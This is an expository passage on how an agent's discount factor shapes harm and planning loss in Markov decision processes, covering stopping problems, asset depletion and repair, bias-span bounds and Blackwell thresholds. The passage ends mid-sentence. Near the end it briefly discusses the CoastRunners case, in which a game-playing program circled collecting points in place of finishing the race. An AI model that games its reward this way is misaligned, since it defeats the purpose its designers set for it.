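Deciding to liquidate an asset often means deciding when to do it. Suppose the sale price of a stand of timber starts at 10 and rises by 1 each year, and the timber pays nothing until the owner sells it. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as γ times next year's price exceeds this year's, which holds until the price reaches γ/(1−γ). An owner with γ = 0.9 sells at once for 10, one with γ = 0.95 waits nine years and sells for 19, and one with γ = 0.99 waits 89 years and sells for 99. Discounted at Γ = 0.99, these three sales are worth 10, 17.4 and 40.5.

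Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, study a large class of problems in which an agent receives a stream of payments and can stop at any time to collect a final payment. Both the stream and the final payment may be random, and payments in the stream may at times be negative. They prove that if the final payment is never negative, the more patient of two agents never stops earlier and values the right to the whole stream at least as much.

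They also prove that when two agents have different discount factors, an evaluator at least as patient as both values the more patient agent's stopping time at least as highly as the other's. Making an agent slightly more patient therefore never increases the planning loss in problems of this kind, even if the agent remains far less patient than the evaluator.

The theorem covers discounting that does not follow a fixed factor, provided the weights are known in advance. One agent then counts as more patient than another if the ratio of its weight to the other's never falls as the delay grows. Quah and Strulovici also do not require the payments to follow any particular pattern. Their results apply to a worker who learns about the labor market while looking for a job, and imply that a more patient worker searches for longer.

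For constant discount factors, the main step of the proof is short. Let R_t be the value under γ of what remains at step t if the agent follows its own stopping plan. The payment at step t is R_t − γR_{t+1}. Substituting this into the value under Γ gives

value under Γ = R_0 + (Γ−γ) E[ R_1 + ΓR_2 + Γ²R_3 + … ],

where the sum ends when the agent stops and its last R is the final payment. None of the remaining values is negative on average at the time the agent reaches it, because the agent could otherwise have done better by stopping there. So the same plan is worth at least as much under Γ as under γ. This holds from any later step too. Whenever continuing is worth more to the impatient agent than the final payment, it is also worth more to the patient one.

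The theorem applies only if the agent is free to stop at any time. For example, if a project pays 2, −3 and 4 on three successive steps, with no final payment, any agent takes the 2 and then continues only if γ exceeds 0.75, because the discounted 4 must outweigh the loss of 3. The more patient agent therefore stops later, consistent with the theorem. But if the agent may only refuse the project at the start or leave after the second payment, the project is worth 2 − 3γ. An agent with a factor of 0.6 accepts it and stays for two steps, while one with a factor of 0.9 refuses. Under the original rules nobody would choose to leave after the second payment, because leaving after the first is better.

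The condition on the final payment matters for a similar reason. Quah and Strulovici mention a chore that gets worse the longer it is delayed. An impatient agent puts it off, while a patient agent may do it immediately. They also cite Amartya Sen's example of a more patient agent who stops polluting earlier.

Zurek and Chen's asset is one of these exceptions if "stopping" means giving up heavy use, since the patient agent gives it up at once and the impatient agent never does. The theorem does not apply because, once the asset fails, the agent can no longer escape the loss by switching to the careful action. Greater patience can lead an agent to stop a practice that destroys an asset sooner, even though it leads an agent to sell a productive asset later.

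Agents can often influence the payments as well as decide when to stop. A patient agent may then stop earlier than an impatient one, even with no final payment. In Quah and Strulovici's counterexample, an agent moves forward along a line at a speed of 1 or 2. The rewards are very high between positions 1 and 10 and very negative beyond 10, so every agent stops at 10. Before position 1, moving slowly brings a small reward and moving fast a small loss. A sufficiently patient agent gains by hurrying through this stretch to reach the high rewards sooner, so it stops half a unit of time before the impatient agent.

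The usual order returns if the payments always rise with the quantity the agent controls, such as a capital stock, if that quantity moves continuously with some random variation the agent cannot reduce, and if there is no final payment. The more patient agent then keeps the stock at least as high at every moment and stops no earlier. Quah and Strulovici apply this result to companies in debt, whose shareholders must decide how to run the business and when to give it up. Companies whose shareholders have a lower discount rate go bankrupt later.

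### Extraction that needs investment

In all the harmful cases so far, using up the asset brings in money immediately. The owner of a mine or oil field, however, must pay for shafts, wells and machinery before selling anything. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, argues that a lower discount rate therefore does not always increase conservation, although most economists had assumed it did.

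Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, explains why a higher discount rate can either encourage or discourage extraction. The higher rate lowers the value of ore left in the ground, which encourages the owner to extract it, but it also raises the cost of the capital that extraction requires. The second effect can be stronger for minerals that need a lot of capital to extract.

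Suppose a mine costs 30 to open and then pays 5 per step for 20 steps, starting one step after the investment. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the income at 39.5 and opens the mine. With γ = 0.8, the income is worth only 19.8, so the agent leaves the ore in the ground. The break-even discount rate is about 15.8%, and an agent with a higher rate does not open the mine.

Here the impatient agent does no harm under Γ if the default is to leave the ore alone, because the agent leaves it alone too. It still has a planning loss of 60, since the mine would have been worth 60 under Γ = 0.99. As with any investment, impatience can only make the agent too reluctant to open the mine.

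The restraint disappears once somebody has paid for the mine. An agent with γ = 0.8 that inherits the mine can collect an income worth 19.8 at no further cost, and will do so if the ore earns nothing while it stays in the ground. Boats cause a similar problem in fisheries. Clark added an initial investment to the model in 1972 and found, by Mitchell's account, that an owner who buys boats while fish are plentiful has too many once the stock has fallen to its long-run level. The cost of the boats then no longer discourages fishing, because the owner has already paid it.

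## Using up an asset that can be restored

Some assets recover after overuse. A pasture that cattle have stripped bare grows back, though it feeds no cattle in the meantime. The possibility of recovery reduces the loss from overuse but makes overuse attractive to more agents.

As in the irreversible example, the asset gives a reward of 0.5 per step if the agent keeps it and 1 per step if the agent exploits it, and each step of exploitation has a 1/T chance of depleting it. Here, however, a depleted asset, which gives a reward of 0, has a 1/m chance of returning to the good state at each step, so recovery takes m steps on average. The default policy is to keep the asset.

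Consider an agent that normally keeps the asset and could exploit it for a single step. The extra reward is 0.5. If the asset becomes depleted, the agent loses 0.5 at every step until it recovers, and the discounted total of that loss is

0.5 × (γ + γ²(1 − 1/m) + γ³(1 − 1/m)² + …) = 0.5 / (r + 1/m),

where r is the agent's discount rate. Depletion happens with probability 1/T, so the extra step is worthwhile when 0.5 exceeds 1/T times this loss, which simplifies to

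r > 1/T − 1/m.

If exploiting for one step is worthwhile, it is worthwhile whenever the asset is in the good state, so the agent either always exploits or never does. When m is at most T, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so every agent exploits. When the damage is permanent, 1/m is zero and the threshold is 1/T, as in the irreversible version. The chance of recovery therefore has the same effect on the agent's choice as an equal increase in its discount rate.

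An agent that always exploits, starting in the good state, gets

V = (1 + mr) / (1 + mr + m/T) × 1/(1−γ).

The evaluator uses the same formula with Γ and its own discount rate. With T = 50, m = 150 and Γ = 0.999, keeping the asset is worth 500 and exploiting it is worth about 277. The harm and the planning loss are both 223. If the damage were permanent, exploiting the asset would be worth 48.

The exploited asset spends a quarter of its time in the good state, so the gain is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The agent that exploits the asset is ahead in expected total reward for about the first 106 steps and behind after that. As Γ approaches 1, the share of value lost approaches one half, whereas it approaches 1 when the damage is permanent.

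### Faster repair tempts more patient agents

If the asset can recover in 150 steps, the threshold discount rate for T = 50 falls from 2% to 1.33%. The table shows how the threshold and the loss change with the recovery time, for T = 50 and Γ = 0.999.

| Average recovery time m | Agent exploits if γ is below | Value of exploiting under Γ | Loss under Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9967 | 469 | 31 |
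| 100 | 0.9901 | 355 | 145 |
| 150 | 0.9868 | 277 | 223 |
| 500 | 0.9823 | 130 | 370 |
| Never recovers | 0.9804 | 48 | 452 |

An agent with γ = 0.95 exploits the asset in every row, so faster recovery always reduces the loss it causes. But an agent with γ = 0.985 keeps the asset if the damage would be permanent or recovery would take 210 steps or more. If recovery takes 209 steps, this agent exploits the asset and the evaluator loses 276, a loss that would not occur if the damage were permanent. The loss shrinks as recovery gets faster than this, and at 52 steps or fewer the evaluator also prefers exploitation.

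### Problems in which the agent can always recover

The repairable asset is a weakly communicating MDP, a class of problems in which there is a general limit on the damage from impatience. An MDP is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, apart from states that it leaves for good whatever it does, such as a start-up phase. No choice can then permanently prevent the agent from reaching the best states, so the best achievable gain, g*, is the same from every starting state.

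Starting in a bad state can still reduce total reward, and the span of the best long-run policy's bias, written H, measures this loss. In the example, if an agent's policy is to keep the asset but it starts with the asset depleted, it gets 0.5 less reward per step for an average of 150 steps, so H = 75.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, proved that H limits the loss in gain. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the MDP is weakly communicating, and that the agent's effective horizon is at least H. As Zurek and Chen restate the result, a policy that is optimal under γ has a gain g that satisfies

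g* − g ≤ 8(1−γ)H.

If the policy falls short of the optimum under γ by some amount, the bound rises by 3(1−γ) times that amount.

For a policy that is exactly optimal under γ, a short argument gives the same bound without the factor of 8. It uses a result from *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) that, for every policy and every discount factor, the discounted value differs from gain/(1−γ) by at most the span of the policy's bias. Over any fixed number of steps, a policy's expected total reward differs from its gain times the number of steps by at most that span. Discounting is equivalent to stopping at a random time, so the same limit applies to the discounted value. This limit holds even when the discount factor is far from 1, whereas Blackwell's formula has a remainder that vanishes only as the discount factor approaches 1.

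The best long-run policy is therefore worth at least g*/(1−γ) − H from any state. The agent's policy is optimal under γ, so it is worth at least as much. Wang and colleagues' proof supplies the other step, which is that a policy's gain is the average of (1−γ) times its discounted value over the states it visits in the long run. This holds because an agent that starts in a state drawn from that long-run distribution expects a reward of g at every step, for a discounted total of g/(1−γ). Multiplying the lower bound by 1−γ and averaging gives

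g* − g ≤ (1−γ)H.

In the example, exploitation lowers the gain by 0.25. The bound rules this out once (1−γ) × 75 is below 0.25, which requires an effective horizon of more than 300 steps, or 2,400 with the factor of 8. The agent actually stops exploiting at a horizon of 76 steps. At that threshold, the bound without the factor of 8 exceeds the actual loss in gain by a factor of about 1 + m/T, which is 4 here and close to 2 when recovery is barely slower than depletion. The bound is therefore fairly accurate when repair is quick, but greatly overstates the loss when repair is slow.

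### Why H is at most the travel time

The main quantity in the bound has a simple upper limit. An agent in a bad state can always travel to a better one and then act as if it had started there, so it loses only what it could have earned on the way. Bartlett and Tewari (2012) show in *REGAL* that if no reward is negative, the difference in bias between two states is at most g* times the expected number of steps from the worse state to the better one, under any policy that makes the trip.

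In the asset example, the journey from the depleted state takes 150 steps and g* is 0.5, so the limit is 75. H equals this limit because the agent earns nothing on the way.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, g* is at most 1, so H is at most the time needed to reach the best state from the worst-placed one. That time is at most the diameter of the MDP, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route.

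H can be far smaller than the travel time if the rewards in the bad state are almost as high as in the good one. In an example from Bartlett and Tewari, one state gives a reward slightly below 1 per step and the other gives 1 forever. If the worse state gives 0.9 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving it, leaving takes 100 steps on average, but H is 10. The diameter is infinite because the agent can never return to the worse state, but this doesn't affect the loss in gain because the agent has no reason to return.

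### Problems in which the agent can lose the best states for good

The argument for the bound fails when damage is permanent. It averages over the states that the agent visits in the long run, and an agent that has destroyed the asset stays in the depleted state. The best achievable gain from that state is 0, so the agent is doing as well as it can there. The average does not account for the higher gain that was available at the start.

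H does not reveal the problem either, since it is 0 in the irreversible example.

The second quantity that Zurek and Chen add to H is the transient time B, the longest expected time that any policy can spend in temporary states, which it eventually leaves for good. It measures how much farther ahead an agent must look to know which set of states it will end up in. Their theorem covers every finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. If the effective horizon is at least B + H, a policy that is optimal under γ satisfies

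g* − g ≤ 3(1−γ)(B + H)

from every starting state. In the permanent version with T = 50, B is 50 and H is 0. Exploitation costs 0.5 in gain, and the theorem rules it out at effective horizons above 300 steps. The actual threshold is 51.

However, B also includes time in temporary states that do no lasting damage. If the asset can be repaired, an agent that keeps it but starts with it depleted spends an average of 150 steps in a state it never returns to. B is therefore 150, although the agent has lost nothing permanently.

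In *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2025) replace B with what they call the gain-dropping time. This is the largest expected number of steps, over all policies and starting states, on which the agent takes an action that lowers the expected value of the best gain still achievable. It is never more than B, and it is zero whenever the best gain is the same from every state. For the repairable asset it is therefore 0 instead of 150. When damage is permanent it is 50, because every step of exploitation puts the asset at risk.

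The 2025 paper also divides the loss in gain into the part caused by moving to states with worse long-run prospects and the part caused by acting badly among the states where the agent ends up. The first part is at most the time a policy spends on actions that can lower the best achievable gain, multiplied by the largest expected drop per step. In the permanent version, each step of exploitation has a 1 in 50 chance of lowering the best achievable gain by 0.5, an expected drop of 0.01. Multiplying this by 50 steps gives 0.5, which is the entire loss.

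The new quantity does not improve every bound. Write K for the gain-dropping time. For a policy that is optimal under γ, with γ at least 0.5, the paper's general result implies

g* − g ≤ (1−γ)(K + 1)(4 + 7(H + K + HK)).

The next table compares the bounds for T = 50 and, in the repairable case, m = 150.

| Bound on the loss in gain | Repairable: horizon that rules out exploitation | Permanent: horizon that rules out exploitation |
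|---|---|---|
| (1−γ)H | 300 | does not apply |
| 8(1−γ)H | 2,400 | does not apply |
| 3(1−γ)(B + H) | 2,700 | 300 |
| Bound with the gain-dropping time K | 2,116 | 36,108 |
| Actual threshold | 76 | 51 |

The newer bound is better than the one with B when the asset can recover, but much worse when it cannot, because it multiplies K by itself instead of adding it once. In some problems the paper allows a smaller quantity in place of H + K + HK, which halves the last figure but does not change the comparison. Zurek and Chen designed the result for a different purpose, analyzing algorithms that compute only an approximate solution.

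### From a loss in gain to a loss under Γ

Boone's inequality also converts these results into values under the evaluation discount factor. The value of the agent's policy differs from g/(1−Γ) by at most the span of the policy's bias. For the exploited asset, that span is 37.5, because an agent starting with a depleted asset misses an average income of 0.25 for 150 steps. The policy's value under Γ = 0.999 is therefore within 37.5 of 250. Keeping the asset is worth exactly 500 from the good state, so the loss is between 212.5 and 287.5. The exact loss is 223.

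More generally, Zurek and Chen reproduce a lemma by which no policy in a weakly communicating MDP is worth more than g*/(1−Γ) + H. This gives

planning loss ≤ (g* − g)/(1−Γ) + H + (span of the agent's bias).

The first term grows with the evaluator's effective horizon while the other two stay fixed, so even a small permanent fall in gain dominates the loss when the evaluator is patient enough.

The last term is inconvenient, because the agent's policy may have a large bias span even when H is small. The formula from the proof about stopping times removes it. That formula writes the value of the agent's policy under Γ as a weighted sum of its remaining values under γ. Each remaining value is at least g*/(1−γ) − H, and the weights add up to (1−γ)/(1−Γ). The policy is therefore worth at least (g* − (1−γ)H)/(1−Γ) under Γ, and

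planning loss ≤ H × (1 + (1−γ)/(1−Γ)).

The fraction is the evaluator's effective horizon divided by the agent's. If H is 10, γ is 0.99 and Γ is 0.999, the loss is at most 110, compared with a highest conceivable value of 1,000. If H is 75 and the agent exploits the asset, the bound is above 1,000, which is too high to be useful. The bound is useful only when the agent's effective horizon is well above H.

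### What an observer can estimate

An observer can estimate the gain of the agent's current policy from a long record of its rewards. The average times to depletion and recovery are also easy to estimate if both events happen often. An observer with a simulator that can try any action in any state can also estimate the diameter. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) describes a procedure that, with high probability, returns a number between the diameter and four times the diameter. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the square of the diameter. Since H is at most the diameter, the returned number is also an upper limit on H, though possibly a very loose one.

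H itself is much harder to estimate. Tuynman and colleagues prove that no function of H and the numbers of states and actions bounds the number of samples needed for a close upper estimate of H. In their three-state example, two policies have almost the same gain. H is 0.5 if one is slightly better, but it can be in the hundreds or more if the other is, because the best policy then depends on a state that is slow to reach. Estimating H therefore requires finding out which policy is better, which can take arbitrarily many samples if the gains are close enough.

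The asset example has a similar difficulty, because no finite wait can prove that recovery is impossible. Suppose an asset has stayed depleted for 450 steps. If recovery took 150 steps on average, the chance of waiting that long would be only about 5%, so the observer can reasonably reject that figure. But an asset that takes 10,000 steps on average to recover would have a 96% chance of still being depleted. For that asset, H is 5,000 and B is 10,000. If the damage is permanent, H is 0 and B is 50.

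Unvisited states cause the same problem. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) points out that a learning algorithm cannot determine whether such states are reachable. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid position, but a player who starts with a complete wall can never produce it. The paper's algorithm treats a move to an unvisited state as impossible once it has tried the relevant action often enough without reaching that state, but it occasionally reconsiders this assumption.

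Learning a good policy does not require knowing any of these quantities. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that a planner can estimate the transition probabilities from samples and then maximize the average reward in the estimated model, without discounting. The number of samples it needs for a given accuracy is proportional to the diameter, up to a logarithmic factor, and it does not need to know the diameter in advance. But to guarantee that a particular γ is large enough, an evaluator still needs an upper bound on H, and also on B or the gain-dropping time if some damage may be permanent.

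## A one-time bonus, a small permanent loss, and the Blackwell threshold

An agent can also do lasting damage without destroying anything, by accepting a slightly lower income forever in return for a single payment. Boone gives an example with one decision. One path pays 1 at every step. The other pays 1 − d at every step, plus a bonus of e on the first. To the agent the two paths are worth

1/(1−γ) and (1−d)/(1−γ) + e,

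so it takes the bonus when

e > d/(1−γ), or equivalently γ < 1 − d/e.

With d = 0.1 and e = 5, the threshold is 0.98. An agent with γ = 0.95 values the bonus path at 23 and the steady path at 20, so it takes the bonus. Under Γ = 0.999, the bonus path is worth 905 and the steady path 1,000. If the default policy follows the steady path, the harm and the planning loss are each 95.

The agent has in effect sold a tenth of its income for 5, so the threshold has the same form as the one for selling a whole asset. The lost income adds up to the bonus after 50 steps, and an agent takes the bonus if its effective horizon is shorter than that. For a bonus of 5 and these two discount factors, the choice is harmful for any d between 0.005 and 0.25. The evaluator would also take the bonus if d were smaller, and the agent would refuse it if d were larger.

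### A horizon long enough for the best average reward

Boone extends the example to every finite MDP. Take a policy π whose gain g is below the best achievable gain g* from some starting state. Let H be the span of the best long-run policy's bias, as before, and let H_π be the span of the bias of π. By the inequality used in the previous section, the best long-run policy is worth at least g*/(1−γ) − H, and π is worth at most g/(1−γ) + H_π. So π cannot be optimal under γ if

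1/(1−γ) > (H + H_π) / (g* − g).

An agent will always choose a policy with the best gain if its effective horizon exceeds this ratio for every policy and starting state where the gain is below the best. In the bonus example, H is 0, H_π is 5 and the gap in gain is 0.1, so the bound is 50 steps, which is exact in this case.

The ratio is less accurate for the assets in the previous sections. For the repairable asset with T = 50 and m = 150, it is (75 + 37.5)/0.25, or 450 steps, while the agent stops exploiting at 76. If the damage is permanent, the ratio is 50/0.5, or 100 steps, while the actual threshold is 51. The 100 steps are closer to the threshold than the 300 steps from Zurek and Chen's bound with the transient time. But their bound needs only two quantities, whereas Boone's requires the gain and bias of every inferior policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the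 number of states.

Boone therefore adds a weaker bound that can be computed in polynomial time. It replaces H + H_π with twice the range of the rewards multiplied by the longest expected travel time between two states, under the policy that makes the trip slowest. To find the smallest gap in gain, one forces each action in each state in turn and recomputes the best gain. The method works only if every policy keeps returning to every state, so it does not apply to the repairable asset, where a careful owner never returns to the depleted state.

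A policy with the best gain can still be a poor choice. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 2 after ten steps, every policy has a gain of 0, yet any evaluator with Γ above 0.933 prefers to wait. Ruling out every disagreement between γ and Γ therefore requires a stricter standard than the gain.

### Why the ranking of policies eventually settles

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal under all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof, which starts from the equations for a policy's value. There is one for each state:

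V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. These equations are linear in the unknown values. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as one determinant divided by another. The entries of both determinants are constants or simple expressions in γ, so each determinant is a polynomial in γ. The one in the denominator is never zero when γ is below 1.

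The difference in value between two policies is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it has finitely many zeros unless the policies always tie. In Boone's example, the difference is (d − e(1−γ))/(1−γ), which has a single zero at γ = 1 − d/e.

A finite MDP has finitely many policies and states, so there are finitely many ties between policies, and the last one occurs at some discount factor below 1. If a policy is optimal at some γ above the last tie, it stays optimal as the discount factor rises toward 1. Its lead over a rival changes continuously, so the lead could become negative only by passing through zero, which would be another tie. The policy is therefore Blackwell-optimal.

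The proof fails if there are infinitely many policies, because policies can tie at discount factors ever closer to 1. Suppose an agent can wait any number of steps k and then receive 1 − 1/k per step forever. The best wait is about 10 steps when γ = 0.99 and about 100 steps when γ = 0.9999. It keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy has the best gain, and the best bias among the policies with that gain. But policies can tie on both. For example, a reward of 2 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps have the same gain and bias, though every agent that discounts prefers the first. Dewanto and Gallagher describe Arthur Veinott's 1969 method for such cases, which compares further terms in the expansion of the discounted value, using each one to break the ties left by those before it. In an MDP with n states,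 n such comparisons are enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

### A Blackwell-optimal policy and the Blackwell threshold

A Blackwell-optimal policy may be optimal from some discount factor upwards while another policy ties with it at a higher factor. The Blackwell threshold has to lie above all such ties, since it is the smallest factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik found that earlier work had often confused the two numbers, and they illustrate the difference with three actions:

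| Action | Rewards | Value under γ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 now | 1 |
| B | 6 after one step, −8 after two | 6γ − 8γ² |
| C | 8/3 after one step, −16/9 after two | 1 − (1 − 4γ/3)² |

Action B is better than A only for factors between 0.25 and 0.5. Action C is never better than A, but it is equally good at exactly 0.75. So A is the only Blackwell-optimal choice and is optimal for every factor from 0.5 upwards, but the tie with C makes the Blackwell threshold 0.75. An agent with γ = 0.75 may choose C, which is worth 0.89 under Γ = 0.999, giving a planning loss of 0.11.

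For an agent that calculates exactly, the distinction matters only at isolated factors like this one. An agent that makes small errors can also choose wrongly at nearby factors. With γ = 0.76 it values C at 0.9998, so an error of 0.001 could lead it to choose C even though its factor is above the threshold.

If γ is above the Blackwell threshold and the agent plans exactly, its policy is optimal under every larger Γ and the planning loss is zero. The agent then does no harm relative to any default policy it could have followed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a less patient agent may choose the same policy, as every agent with a discount factor below 0.25 does here.

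### Upper limits on the threshold

Finding the exact threshold may require comparing an enormous number of policies, so researchers have looked for upper bounds that depend only on the size of the problem. Suppose the problem has n states, every reward is a whole number between −W and W, and every probability is a multiple of 1/M. If M is 1, nothing is random. Fractional rewards can be multiplied by a common number to make them whole without changing any decision. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because if d in Boone's example could be any positive number, the threshold could be arbitrarily close to 1.

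Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first such limit for MDPs in general. A tie between two policies occurs at a zero of a polynomial whose coefficients can be made whole numbers, and this polynomial also has a zero at 1. Different zeros of such a polynomial must be at least a minimum distance apart, which depends on its degree and the size of its coefficients, so the last tie must be at least that far below 1.

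That distance can be extremely small. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, improved the limit so much that the number of digits in the required horizon fell by a factor that grows in proportion to n. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, lowered it again. If r is the discount rate at the threshold, they prove that

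1/r ≤ 4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ C(n+1, k),

where k is (n+1)/2 rounded down and C(n+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n+1. The effective horizon at the threshold is 1 + 1/r. The result also covers games in which two opponents each control some of the states.

Part of the improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. At the threshold, some Blackwell-optimal policy must therefore tie with a policy that differs from it in only one state. For such pairs, Allamigeon and colleagues construct polynomials of degree at most n − 1, whereas the earlier ones had degree 2n − 1. They also write the polynomials in terms of the discount rate instead of the discount factor, so they need to keep a zero away from 0 instead of from 1. By a simple rule Cauchy published in 1837, any positive zero of a polynomial with whole-number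 coefficients is at least 1 divided by twice the largest coefficient.

Boone's example has three states, with rewards of 1, 5.9 and 0.9. Multiplying them by 10 and subtracting 34 gives −24, 25 and −25, so W is 25 and M is 1. Neither step changes any decision. The steady path is better when 1 − 49r is positive, so the threshold is a discount rate of 1/49, or a discount factor of 0.98. Cauchy's rule applied to this polynomial gives 1/98. The general formula gives only 1/600, because it allows for coefficients as large as 300.

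| Limit applied to Boone's example | Effective horizon that is certainly long enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) | 2 × 10²³ steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues (2025) | 24,000 steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues (2026) | 601 steps |
| Actual threshold | 50 steps |

The first limit is still useful in theory, because the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. In practice, a discount factor can also be too close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that calculations with limited precision then capture little beyond the gain and the bias, and may miss the finer differences that the large factor was supposed to reveal.

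### Problems with thresholds very close to 1

Some small problems require very long horizons. In a family of examples from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or gamble for a reward of 2W − 1. Each gamble has a 1/M chance of moving the agent to the first of a chain of states. From each state in the chain, the agent moves one state further with probability 1/M and otherwise returns to the start. The last of the n states gives a reward of −1 at every step forever.

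One gamble therefore leads straight to ruin with probability 1/Mⁿ⁻¹. The agent gambles unless this chance, multiplied by the discounted cost of ruin, exceeds the immediate reward. At the threshold,

(2W − 1) Mⁿ⁻¹ r (1 + r)ⁿ⁻² = 1,

so 1/r is at least (2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹.

With seven states, W = 1 and M = 10, the chance of ruin per gamble is one in a million and the effective horizon at the threshold is about a million steps. An agent with γ = 0.99999 has an effective horizon of 100,000 steps and values repeated gambling at about 74,000. To an evaluator with an effective horizon of 10 million steps, the same policy is worth about −8.1 million, while staying put is worth 0.

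The general limit for a problem of this size is 280 million steps, so the example comes within a factor of 280 of it. Both contain the same power of M, and the gap comes mostly from C(n+1, k), which grows exponentially with the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open whether harder examples exist or the limit is too high.

The example is much weaker without randomness, because M is then 1 and so is Mⁿ⁻¹. For deterministic problems, Allamigeon and colleagues instead let the agent choose between staying put for a reward of 0 and travelling around a loop. The rewards along the loop are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the loop is worth more than staying when that polynomial is positive at γ. The threshold is the polynomial's largest zero below 1. Finding a hard problem then means finding a polynomial with small coefficients and a zero very close to 1. For a fixed W, the hardest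 known examples need a horizon that grows like exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), where c is a positive constant. The best upper limit grows like exp(c√n log n), with a different constant. Both grow faster than any power of n.

Achieving the best gain requires far less patience in deterministic problems. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that a horizon proportional to Wn³ is enough, and the newer method gives a limit of the same order. With 100 states and rewards between −1 and 1, about 667,000 steps suffice. An agent with this horizon may not be Blackwell optimal, but its policy achieves the best gain. By Boone's inequality, the planning loss then cannot exceed the sum of the two bias spans, however patient the evaluator is. This bound does not apply to the gambling example, because a gambler with too short a horizon ends up with a gain of −1 instead of 0.

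### A small reward nearby and a large one far away

If the size of the problem is unknown, these limits cannot tell an agent which discount factor to use. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, shows with what the paper calls "distracting" problems that no factor below 1 is safe for all of them. An agent starts in a state where it can collect a small reward a at every step. A state N steps away pays 1 at every step, and the states in between pay nothing. Staying is worth a/(1−γ) and leaving is worth γᴺ/(1−γ), so the agent stays if

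a > γᴺ.

The threshold is a^(1/N), which approaches 1 as the distance N grows. With a = 0.01, an agent stays if the better state is at least 459 steps away when γ = 0.99, or at least 4,603 steps away when γ = 0.999. At 500 steps, the agent with γ = 0.99 stays because it values staying at 1 and leaving at 0.66. Under Γ = 0.999, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 606, so the planning loss is 596. If the default is to stay, this loss is a missed opportunity rather than harm.

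An agent that knows both rewards and the distance can calculate the threshold. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three quantities is not enough. For any discount factor below 1 that the agent commits to, some value of the missing quantity makes its policy fall short of the best gain.

These problems are much easier than the gambling example, since the required horizon grows only in proportion to the distance N. With a = 0.01, it is roughly N/4.6. But the agent must choose γ before it knows N, and a learning agent that settles for the small reward may never learn N.

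Denis also tested discount factors just above the threshold, in a version of the problem where the threshold is about 0.847. With a guaranteed accuracy of 0.05 and a discount factor less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold, a learning algorithm chose the small reward in all five runs. With a factor of 0.85 and a looser accuracy of 0.1, it found the Blackwell-optimal policy in all five. Close to the threshold, the two policies have almost the same value under γ, so the algorithm could meet its accuracy guarantee with either. Similarly, the steady path in Boone's example is better by only 0.26 at γ = 0.981, so a larger error could lead an agent to take the bonus and lose 95 under Γ = 0.999.

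Denis mentions a possible real case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which an OpenAI program drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI blamed the reward function. Denis suggests that too low a discount factor could produce the same behavior. That explanation works only if a patient player would value finishing the race more than circling, which Denis does not establish.

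### Agents that dislike risk

Blackwell's theorem is about agents that maximize expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain why it does not carry over directly to agents that also care about risk. If C is the total discounted cost, such an agent minimizes

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)],

where a larger θ gives more weight to bad outcomes. A cost t steps away enters C multiplied by γᵗ, so the agent treats risks at that distance as if its θ were only θγᵗ. As time passes it behaves more and more like an agent that ignores risk, and its best action in the same state can change.

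In a simplified version of their example, the agent faces the same decision every two steps. It can accept an even chance of a cost of 8 on the next step, or incur a cost of 1 now to reduce that chance to 10%. The second option has a much lower average cost but a higher worst-case cost, 9 in total instead of 8. An agent with θ = 2 gives the worst case so much weight that it starts with the first option. It switches to the second once θγᵗ falls below about 1.61, which happens at step 22 if γ is 0.99 and at step 218 if γ is 0.999.

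However close γ is to 1, a sufficiently more patient evaluator with the same θ would switch later and disagree about the steps in between, so no discount factor in this example guarantees agreement with every larger one. The proof of Blackwell's theorem does not apply here because there are infinitely many policies that change over time, and so possibly infinitely many ties between them.

A weaker result still holds. If γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the agent follows at a given step, such as the tenth, is optimal for the long-run average version of the same risk-sensitive criterion when followed forever. How close γ must be depends on the step. Pitera and Stettner proved this with Nicole Bäuerle in 2024. For the version in their 2026 paper, they assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step, but they note that weaker conditions are enough.

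### The threshold and the size of the loss

For an agent that maximizes expected reward, the Blackwell threshold shows whether γ and a larger Γ can lead to different choices. It does not show how much a different choice costs. In Boone's example with a bonus of 5, an agent with γ = 0.95 and an evaluator with Γ = 0.999, the two move in different directions:

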